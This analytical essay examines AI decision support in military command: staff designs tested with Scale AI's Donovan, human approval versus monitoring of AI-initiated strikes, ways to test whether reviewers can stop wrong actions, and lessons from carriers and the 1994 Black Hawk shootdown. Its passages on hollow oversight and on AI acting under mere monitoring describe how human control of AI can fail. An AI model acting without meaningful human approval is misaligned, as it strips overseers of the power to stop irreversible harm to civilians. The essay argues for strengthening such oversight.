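The Adaptive Staff came first overall, though its three scores average 4.23, not the published 4.39. Jensen wrote in Defense One's *AI is about to reshape command structures* that the Adaptive Staff had outperformed the alternatives "in each case", but the published scores put the Relational Staff ahead against the landing. Jensen and Strohmeyer also see a use for the Relational Staff early in a blockade, when a person who notices a political signal might prevent a wider war.

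These scores are weak support for reorganising an army. Nobody ran a headquarters on any of the three designs. The 90 scores for each design came from three programs that answered the same prompts repeatedly, so the statistical tests can show that the programs scored one description higher than another, but not that a staff built on it would plan better. The published scores also leave out the existing staff, so they can't support the study's claim that smaller staffs produced more workable options faster than the existing one.

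In *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, Jensen and Strohmeyer call the results "only illustrative" and recommend several years of experiments, which seems right. An independent team should run some of them, because Jensen and Strohmeyer acknowledge funding from the Pentagon's AI office and Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, whose Donovan platform the study used.

Officers at the US Army War College have used Donovan in exercises, with less encouraging results. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a July 2025 game in which a team asked the software for a plan as soon as the rules allowed. The plan looked sound but did not account for limits on resources. The players noticed this after half an hour, yet one of them still objected, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay. A commander with a Relational Staff might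 have avoided this by comparing several plans, unless all the teams of agents ran on the same model and failed to account for the same limits.

In the second exercise, army strategists worked out a US response to a Chinese cyberattack. Taiwan was not mentioned in the scenario, the strategists' papers or the software's output. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that software trained on past patterns cannot reason about a situation without precedent. But the strategists had overlooked Taiwan too, and the exercise's lead facilitator pointed out the omission. The software failed to catch it, but the episode does not show that the group would have done better without the software.

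Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. They report no comparison with a team that planned without AI, and in the first game Donovan ran on GPT-4o, which newer models have long since surpassed. Their advice is still easy to follow. They recommend that planners think a problem through before consulting the software, and see the software fail in training before relying on it in an operation.

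### Deciding before the software narrows the options

A person who approves a finished list can't choose a target or an alternative that the software left out. A contributor to War on the Rocks calls this the "triage trap" and wants allied governments to agree, before they fully integrate AI into targeting, which judgements must remain human. A commander could, for example, rule out strikes near certain sites or require a senior officer's consent for strikes expected to kill more than a set number of civilians. Automated air defences already work within conditions that people set in advance, and can then complete an engagement without further approval.

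Limits of this kind take no time at the moment of the strike, and people can discuss them without a deadline. The contributor calculates that 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leave about 86 seconds for each decision. This underestimates the review time, because it assumes that one person makes every decision in sequence and that nobody chose any targets beforehand. Ten teams working in parallel would have over 14 minutes for each decision, but even that is little time to weigh a question that a government could have settled months earlier.

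The usual objection is that nobody can foresee every case. In the contributor's own example, an enemy commander is staying near a site of great cultural importance while he takes part in secret ceasefire talks, and he is about to leave for an unknown destination. Under British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser says whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser says whether it would be wise. A rule could settle much of the legal question here, but not whether the strike would be wise.

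Military Times reports a simpler example from a congressional hearing. In Kirkuk in 2004, American squad leader Nick Ellison came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He saw panic on one man's face and ordered his soldiers not to shoot. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. A rule written in advance would probably have allowed the soldiers to fire.

The limits can also be wrong. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told the same hearing that if commanders accept a certain level of civilian harm, the machine works within that decision. Moving judgement earlier therefore gives more power to the people who set the limits, so an audit should examine their choices as well as those of the officer who approves a strike.

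The objection is much weaker against limits on the quality of evidence. The requirement for a recent image when a record is old would have applied at Minab even if its drafters had never thought of schools. Limits on what to strike need an exception that sends cases they fit badly to a person. That person still needs time to think, so early limits can reduce the number of late reviews but not replace them all.

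The contributor also suggests using a second AI system to argue against each recommendation. This could catch more errors, provided the two systems don't rely on the same target record.

### Monitoring instead of approving

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change. Bloomberg saw the unpublished document, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report. According to the doctrine, a human currently initiates actions. In a new chapter on the future of targeting, the Pentagon anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and adds that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems.

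The chapter describes a possible future and does not authorize commanders to work this way now. The doctrine warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight and holds commanders responsible for obeying the law of war whatever tools they use. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. That statement can be true of present systems even if the future described in the chapter comes about.

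The Pentagon's current rule, a 2023 directive, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let the people who command and operate them exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive doesn't require a person to approve every strike, so monitoring could satisfy it if the Pentagon considers that level of judgement appropriate. It covers weapons, and a program that only recommends targets, such as Maven, is not obviously a weapon. A presidential memorandum has given the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy. In mid-September, Military Times still described the 2023 wording as the requirement.

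Approving and monitoring differ most in what happens when the person does nothing. An action that needs approval waits, but a monitored action goes ahead. Suppose software proposes 60 strikes an hour, 5% of them bad, and an officer can check 30 an hour and catches 80% of the bad ones among those.

| In a ten-hour shift | Approving | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes proposed | 600 | 600 |
| Strikes the officer checks | 300 | 300 |
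| Strikes that go ahead unchecked | 0 | 300 |
| Bad strikes that go ahead | 3 | 18 |

Monitoring roughly doubles the number of strikes and leads to six times as many bad ones, although the officer works just as carefully. But approval leaves 300 proposals waiting at the end of the shift, and some of those targets may have moved.

The case for monitoring is strongest against an incoming missile, which may arrive before anyone can approve a response. The case is weak for planned strikes on buildings, because crews receive their orders about 12 hours before the missions and a person usually has time to refuse. Besanson's reversibility test leads to the same distinction, since a monitor has control only if she can step in before the action becomes irreversible.

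Witnesses at the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission hearing on 16 September 2026 doubted that even approval guarantees control. Anna Mysyshyn said that an approval button does not demonstrate control. She questioned whether one person supervising several AI systems can spot a wrong recommendation and intervene in time, and cited Ukraine, where AI had cut some decisions from hours to minutes. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, thought the debate should cover how a system fails in a particular setting and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards, as well as how autonomous it is. A small change in the input can greatly alter a statistical system's output, and nobody may be able to reconstruct why.

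Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed that the Pentagon's annual reports on civilian casualties state whether AI played a part, which the law does not specifically require. This would take little effort and give auditors a list of cases to compare. The witnesses offered arguments and examples, not measurements of how often approval fails. Feldstein asked how far the Pentagon itself was checking the accuracy of its thousands of strikes.

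### Testing a reviewer's power

An organisation can test whether its reviewers are able to stop a wrong action. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the term "fictional human oversight" for a review by someone who lacks the practical means to judge independently. They want organisations to examine whether reviewers have enough time, evidence, expertise, authority and protection from pressure. Similarly, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, write that an overseer must understand when to intervene and have the control to do it. Neither paper tests its proposals in an experiment, but an organisation could turn them into fairly simple checks:

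| What the reviewer needs | A practical test | A bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Compare normal review times with a careful check that has no deadline | Reviews get shorter as the queue grows |
| Evidence | Ask for a verdict from the original images or files before showing the recommendation | The reviewer can open only the system's summary |
| Expertise | Use old cases whose correct answer is now known | The reviewer does no better than an untrained colleague |
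| Authority to refuse | Follow what happens after each refusal | The action usually goes ahead anyway, or people who refuse lose their posts |
| Ability to detect errors | Add known errors to the ordinary queue | The reviewer approves many of them |

Planted errors are the most useful of these tests because they also help to estimate how many real errors get through. Suppose a reviewer catches 10 of 50 planted errors, or 20%, and in the same month refuses six real recommendations that later prove wrong. If the real errors were as hard to spot as the planted ones, there were probably about 30 of them, and she approved 24. The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small, and it will be too low if the testers plant only obvious mistakes.

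The planted cases should include errors in the underlying records. For a targeting staff, one case could be a file that lists a building as a barracks although a recent image shows a playground. Otherwise the test covers the software's mistakes but not the errors that everyone in the chain shares by relying on the same records. The testers also need a reliable way to remove each planted case before anyone acts on it, because in 1979 NORAD launched fighters after test data reached its live displays.

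Reviewers' corrections also need to reach someone who can fix the cause. Gaube and colleagues distinguish correcting a single output from watching the system over days or weeks. Five analysts might each correct one outdated record and regard it as a routine slip. Someone who sees all five corrections can ask whether the whole database is out of date.

To protect reviewers' time, Kasneci and Kasneci propose minimum "review budgets" for safety-critical decisions. If each target requires ten minutes of review, 20 reviewers can handle at most 1,200 in a ten-hour shift. A commander who wants more has to find more reviewers or wait. They also want organisations to decide in advance which failures will make them stop using a system or return to an earlier version. For example, a targeting staff could suspend new approvals whenever its reviewers catch fewer than 80% of planted errors. Someone outside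 the operation should have the authority to enforce this, because the commander will often be in a hurry.

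## How military and civilian organisations differ

A regulator can ground an airline's aircraft over the airline's objections, but hardly anyone outside a military operation can suspend a commander's strikes. Because of differences like this, many people think of military chains as rigid and civilian ones as flexible. The table gives the usual contrast on six points, along with facts that don't fit it well.

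| | Military, usual view | Civilian, usual view | What doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | Seconds or minutes | Days or months | Planning an ordinary air strike takes 72 hours, while a sepsis alert may come 1.4 hours ahead |
| Undoing the act | Impossible | Possible, at a cost | Alerted bomber crews can switch off their engines, but a hospital can't reverse a death |
| An adversary who deceives the sensors | Common | Rare | Fraudsters keep deposits just below a bank's threshold |
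| Refusal and appeal | Subordinates obey and targets have no say | Customers and patients can object | Any sailor on a carrier's flight deck can stop the flights |
| Secrecy | High | Low | It took a lawsuit to obtain records of Medicare's AI trial |
| Who investigates errors | The command itself | Independent bodies and courts | OpenAI reviews its own decisions not to call the police |

### Time, reversibility and deception

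Military organisations often have very little time, but they set some of their deadlines themselves. In 1940 the RAF's controllers had to keep pace with German bombers. But the planners of a war's opening strikes, unlike a doctor treating sepsis, can choose when to act.

Whether an act can be undone matters more for the design of a chain than whether the organisation is military or civilian. Checking afterwards is enough only if the organisation can repair its mistakes. Surgeons and bomber crews both take actions that cannot be undone, so both need checks before they act.

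Deception is harder to guard against. In May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi aircraft fired two missiles at the US frigate *Stark* and killed 37 sailors. Norsk Luftvern's *Blue-on-Blue Air Defence Coordination Challenges* (2026) identifies the aircraft as a converted Falcon 50 business jet in civilian markings, though the US Navy's investigation at the time named a Mirage fighter. An American surveillance aircraft had labelled the attacker friendly, and the ship never fired back. Disguise may not fully explain the label, since the US did not then treat Iraq as an enemy.

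An adversary also makes error rates measured in tests a less reliable guide to performance in use. If software misses 5% of aircraft in tests, an enemy who finds out which 5% can send only those. Banks have the same problem as armies, because fraudsters also exploit the errors they find. Infections don't change in response to a hospital's software, so the error rates a hospital measures this year are a better guide to next year's.

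### Who can stop a landing

The best-known evidence against the idea that military chains of command are rigid comes from American aircraft carriers. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) followed two carriers under four captains, from training off California to the South China Sea. They wanted to know how the ships could do such dangerous work so reliably when almost the entire crew changed about every forty months. Their project started high-reliability research, the study of organisations that do hazardous work with very few failures.

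An aircraft carrier has a steep official hierarchy. Three academics who studied carriers expected constant formal orders and salutes. They often found them, but not during flight operations. During those operations, even the lowest-ranking sailor on the deck has a duty to halt flights immediately if he sees a danger, without asking a superior. Officers may criticise his judgement later, but they don't punish him for being wrong, and they often congratulate him publicly if he was right. Officers plan the next day's flights by arguing in person and by telephone. They ask a superior to decide only when they can't agree, which is rare.

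On an aircraft carrier, many people also check the same action at once. A cable across the deck catches each landing aircraft, and crews must set four separate engines that control the cables to suit the aircraft's weight and speed. Up to a dozen people around the ship may listen as others read out the settings. By April 1987 the carrier *Enterprise* had recorded 250,000 such landings, or about a million settings, without losing an aircraft to a wrong one. That record suggests a true rate of less than about one such loss in 80,000 landings.

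In Sah and Stiglitz's terms, a landing that anyone can stop must pass a long series of approvals. Such a series rejects many good cases, but a pilot who breaks off a landing can usually circle and try again. The checks also don't cause a queue, because everyone listens at the same time.

The power to stop flights is narrower than the lesson people often draw from this research, which is that authority passes to whoever has the relevant knowledge. The organisation scholars Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later called that idea "deference to expertise". Psych Safety, a website on workplace safety, links it to a 1991 paper in which La Porte and a colleague described how authority on carriers shifted as the pace of work rose. Rank still matters in the 1987 account. Rochlin and his co-authors call it the lubricant that makes the informal arrangements work, because officers who know where they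 stand have less reason to hoard information or undermine each other.

The research on carriers doesn't prove that whole navies work this way. *Organizing for Reliability* cautions that the units originally studied were parts of larger organisations and not necessarily typical of them. The research also took place in peacetime. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* reports that accidents destroyed 776 US naval aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015, but these are counts, not rates, and better aircraft and decks must explain much of the fall.

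The high-reliability project also covered civilian organisations. Psych Safety's *Working in Practice But Not in Theory* lists the American air traffic control system and a Californian power company alongside the carriers. The civilian air traffic controllers relied more on fixed rules than the carrier crews did. For example, they kept aircraft five miles apart, a distance chosen to err on the side of safety.

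A flexible unit can also quickly become rigid. In February 2001 the US submarine *Greeneville* surfaced under a Japanese fishing training ship and killed nine people. APSF (2003), an American anaesthesia safety foundation, notes that the sonar operator and another technician had not questioned their captain, although their jobs required it.

### The helicopters that nobody identified

On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. US and allied forces were enforcing a no-fly zone there to protect the Kurds. An AWACS radar surveillance aircraft was controlling both the fighters and the helicopters, and its crew knew the helicopters had entered the zone. The Los Angeles Times' *Elaborate Safety Measures Failed to Avert Disaster* described safeguards that included visual identification in clear daylight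 and four means of radio communication.

Leveson, Allen and Storey's *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model* reconstructs the accident. The lead fighter pilot reported a low, slow aircraft, and an AWACS controller replied that he had nothing on his radar there. When the pilot reported it again, a controller confirmed the radar return but did not say that it might be friendly. The helicopters were transmitting the wrong identification code for the zone because nobody had told their pilots it required a different one. The lead pilot made one pass, compared what he saw with pictures in a book and decided they were Iraqi Hinds, a Russian type of helicopter. His wingman radioed "tally two", which the leader took as confirmation. The wingman later testified that he had meant only that he saw two helicopters.

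Mountains had hidden the Black Hawks from the radar, and the H that marked them as helicopters had disappeared from the AWACS screens. According to *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident*, friendly helicopter symbols reappeared on one officer's screen as the fighters closed in, but nobody on the AWACS warned the pilots.

Scott Snook, an army officer with a doctorate in organisational behaviour, wrote the best-known study of the accident. Its table of contents, listed at Schweitzer Online, has the heading "When Everyone's Responsible No One Is", followed by a section on the "fallacy of social redundancy". Several people on the AWACS could have spoken up, so each could assume someone else would. Sagan makes the same point about backups in nuclear warning.

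Snook adds a slower cause, practical drift, which Princeton University Press describes as the steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure. For example, one AWACS controller normally handed aircraft to a colleague when they entered the no-fly zone. Army helicopters usually stayed close to the zone's border, so crews had stopped handing them over. This saved work and did no harm until the day the helicopters flew deep into the zone.

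Leveson and colleagues dispute Snook's explanation that the handover failed that day because a broken terminal kept the two controllers from sitting next to each other. They object that crews did not hand over helicopters even when the seating was normal. They also give senior officers a larger role in their explanation. The Army's helicopters and the Air Force's fighters had separate chains of command that joined only near the top. The commander at that level flew with an F-16 squadron and saw the helicopters' schedules in its briefings, so he assumed that every squadron had them. But that squadron's leader had made a special effort to get them, and the F-15 pilots had no such list.

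Many people were also listening on the carriers, but they had drilled together for weeks and knew each other's jobs, so they noticed at once when something was out of place. The AWACS crew was working together for the first time, after one simulator session instead of the required two. There was no written procedure for controlling helicopters in the zone. Two experienced staff were on board to help the new crew, but one was taking a break in the galley and the other was reading and napping in the rest area.

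Looser rules would not have saved the helicopters. Pilots who met an unknown aircraft had to report it to an officer on the AWACS, and GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997) found that he had the authority to stop an attack. The F-15 pilots did not contact him. About a week earlier, F-15 pilots had at first ignored an order from an officer in that post to break off another interception. The pilots also had no need to hurry, since slow helicopters posed no serious threat to their jets. On the carriers, junior people were free to stop an action, but over Iraq two pilots started one without the required consent. It is usually safer to allow flexibility in stopping an irreversible act than in starting one.

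### Mission command and AI

Armies have their own doctrine of flexibility, called mission command. A superior explains what a unit must achieve and why, and subordinates choose how to do it. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* quotes NATO's definition of a style that "describes the 'what', without necessarily prescribing the 'how'". The idea dates from Prussian reforms of the 19th century, when armies had become too fast and too spread out for one general to direct a battle. If distance was the reason for delegating, a general who can see every platoon on a screen may question whether to keep doing it. In the 1990s, an American officer predicted that mission command would end with the last company commander who had no digital equipment.

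Matei and Reed (2025) argue in *Mission Command’s Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* that AI can strengthen mission command. In their scheme, units send large amounts of raw data upwards, software condenses it, and each level gets back only what it needs. A platoon leader might receive an analysis of the ground ahead, and a brigade's staff a short list of options. The platoon leader can then decide without waiting for headquarters. Matei and Reed acknowledge that the view of the battlefield this data provides may also tempt senior leaders "to hover over every tactical decision", but think careful design can prevent this.

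*The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* quotes the French Army's observation that centralising digital tools and bureaucracy can slow or discourage subordinates' initiative. The article treats central and local control as two ends of a scale, and says commanders should move along it as the situation changes. Enemy jamming favours local control, because a unit that has lost contact with headquarters must decide for itself.

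A senior officer who wants to control every detail will run out of time. Suppose he oversees 30 platoons that each need two decisions an hour, and each decision takes him two minutes. He faces 60 decisions an hour and can make only 30. He must leave the other 30 to the platoon leaders, postpone them or let software make them. In practice, he will probably interfere in the few cases he happens to notice.

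A less visible risk of Matei and Reed's scheme is that, as with a bank's fraud filter, real authority may pass to whoever configures the software that selects what a platoon leader sees. The platoon leader may be free to choose how to attack a column of vehicles without any way of learning that it is carrying refugees. Neither article measures whether AI has changed who decides. An army could find out by counting how often headquarters gives units detailed orders before and after the software is introduced, and how often units depart from the software's suggestions.

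### Learning from an error and holding someone to account

Investigators need witnesses to talk freely, and the public wants someone to answer for the harm. These aims conflict because people say less when their words may be used to punish them.

The US Air Force separates safety investigations from accident investigations. In a safety investigation, witnesses are promised confidentiality, and the findings stay within the Air Force's safety staff. An accident investigation gathers evidence for lawsuits and discipline, and more of it becomes public. On the day of the Black Hawk shootdown, the local commander ordered a safety investigation and chose a former commander of the operation's air forces to lead it. The leader's independence was limited, since he might have had to judge practices from his own time in command. Later that day the Secretary of Defense ordered an accident investigation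 because more of it could be made public, and the safety investigation ended.

The threat of punishment soon affected the testimony. Leveson and colleagues write that the pilots' explanations immediately after the shootdown differed significantly from those they gave a week later, when they faced possible charges of negligent homicide. The AWACS crew disagreed about who was responsible for tracking unknown aircraft, and the fear of court martial makes it impossible to establish what each of them really believed.

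Accountability was limited too. The military investigated 14 officers and tried one, the AWACS officer who supervised the controllers, who was acquitted. Ten others received letters, from reprimands to counselling, and three faced no action. The Air Force's chief of staff later barred the two pilots from flying, and three of the AWACS crew from controlling aircraft, for at least three years. GAO found no sign of improper pressure on the accident board, but it could not rule it out for the disciplinary decisions, because the Pentagon refused to let it interview the officers who made them. GAO also noted that the accident board's report omitted the pilots' duty to contact the officer on the AWACS.

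One advantage of an inquiry inside a command is that the people who receive its findings can order changes at once. Commanders put helicopter flight times on the daily air tasking order within 24 hours of the shootdown, and the Pentagon and the Air Force eventually made hundreds of corrections. But a command can also withhold its findings, as the Pentagon has done with its report on the Minab school.

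Civil aviation assigns learning and accountability to different bodies. In the US, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes. It has been independent of the transport department since 1975, so it can criticise the regulator as well as the airline. It cannot punish anyone or force anyone to adopt its recommendations, and by law its conclusions about causes cannot be used in lawsuits for damages. Victims' families can sue separately, and courts can make an airline hand over documents and pay compensation. Courts are better at accountability than at learning, since they focus on who is liable, and lawyers advise witnesses to say little. Courts can also be slow, as they were in the Robodebt case. The Royal Commission on Robodebt, which could also compel evidence, reported more than three years after the scheme ended.

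Confidential reporting is meant to find errors before anyone gets hurt. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood an instruction and descended too early, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a crew from another airline had nearly made the same mistake in the same place. That crew told its company, but the warning did not reach other airlines. Since 1976 pilots, controllers and mechanics have been able to report such incidents to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names before it shares the reports. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

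People choose whether to send reports to NASA, so the reports can't show how common an error is. Nor do they hold any individual to account. But they can carry a warning from someone with no authority to people who can act on it, and the analyst's 2019 note about Minab needed to reach such people. The Air Force also offers confidentiality, so the main difference is who controls it. In 1994 one order replaced the confidential inquiry with a public one. In civil aviation, a lawsuit or crash investigation does not shut down NASA's reporting system.

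### Emergency medicine and military procurement

An emergency department resembles a combat unit on most of the six points. After a cardiac arrest, the chance of survival falls by about 7 to 10% with each minute without treatment. The first nurse to arrive therefore starts chest compressions without asking for approval, and an unconscious patient cannot refuse or appeal. When something goes wrong, colleagues from the same hospital often carry out the first review, much as officers do within a command. The biggest difference is that no enemy is trying to mislead the staff.

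Many hospitals have adopted ideas from high-reliability research. Astion explains in *Deferring to Expertise in a High-Reliability Laboratory* that the most senior person in an emergency may not know the most about the problem. The first Barnes-Jewish alert trial suggested that the person with the knowledge also needs the power to act.

Military procurement works much like civilian procurement. Officials take months or years to buy a system, can cancel a contract, and have to follow published rules. A company that loses a bid for a US military contract can protest to the Government Accountability Office, which normally has 100 days to decide, or go to court. Palantir, which now makes Maven, won a lawsuit it filed against the US Army in 2016 for planning to develop an intelligence system without properly considering products already on the market.

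Silver and colleagues cite a finding that only a quarter of companies experimenting with AI have gained real value from it. They see the same problem in the Pentagon, which has spent billions of dollars on AI without adopting it widely. They blame habits and structures more than the technology. One of their remedies is to move decisions to lower levels wherever possible, and they point to Ukraine, which placed Palantir engineers with its frontline units.

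An army also has time during procurement to be careful about targeting. A contract could, for example, require the software to enforce the rule that someone must check an old target record against a recent image. The officials who write that contract have months to think about it, while an officer working through a list of 1,000 targets may have minutes.
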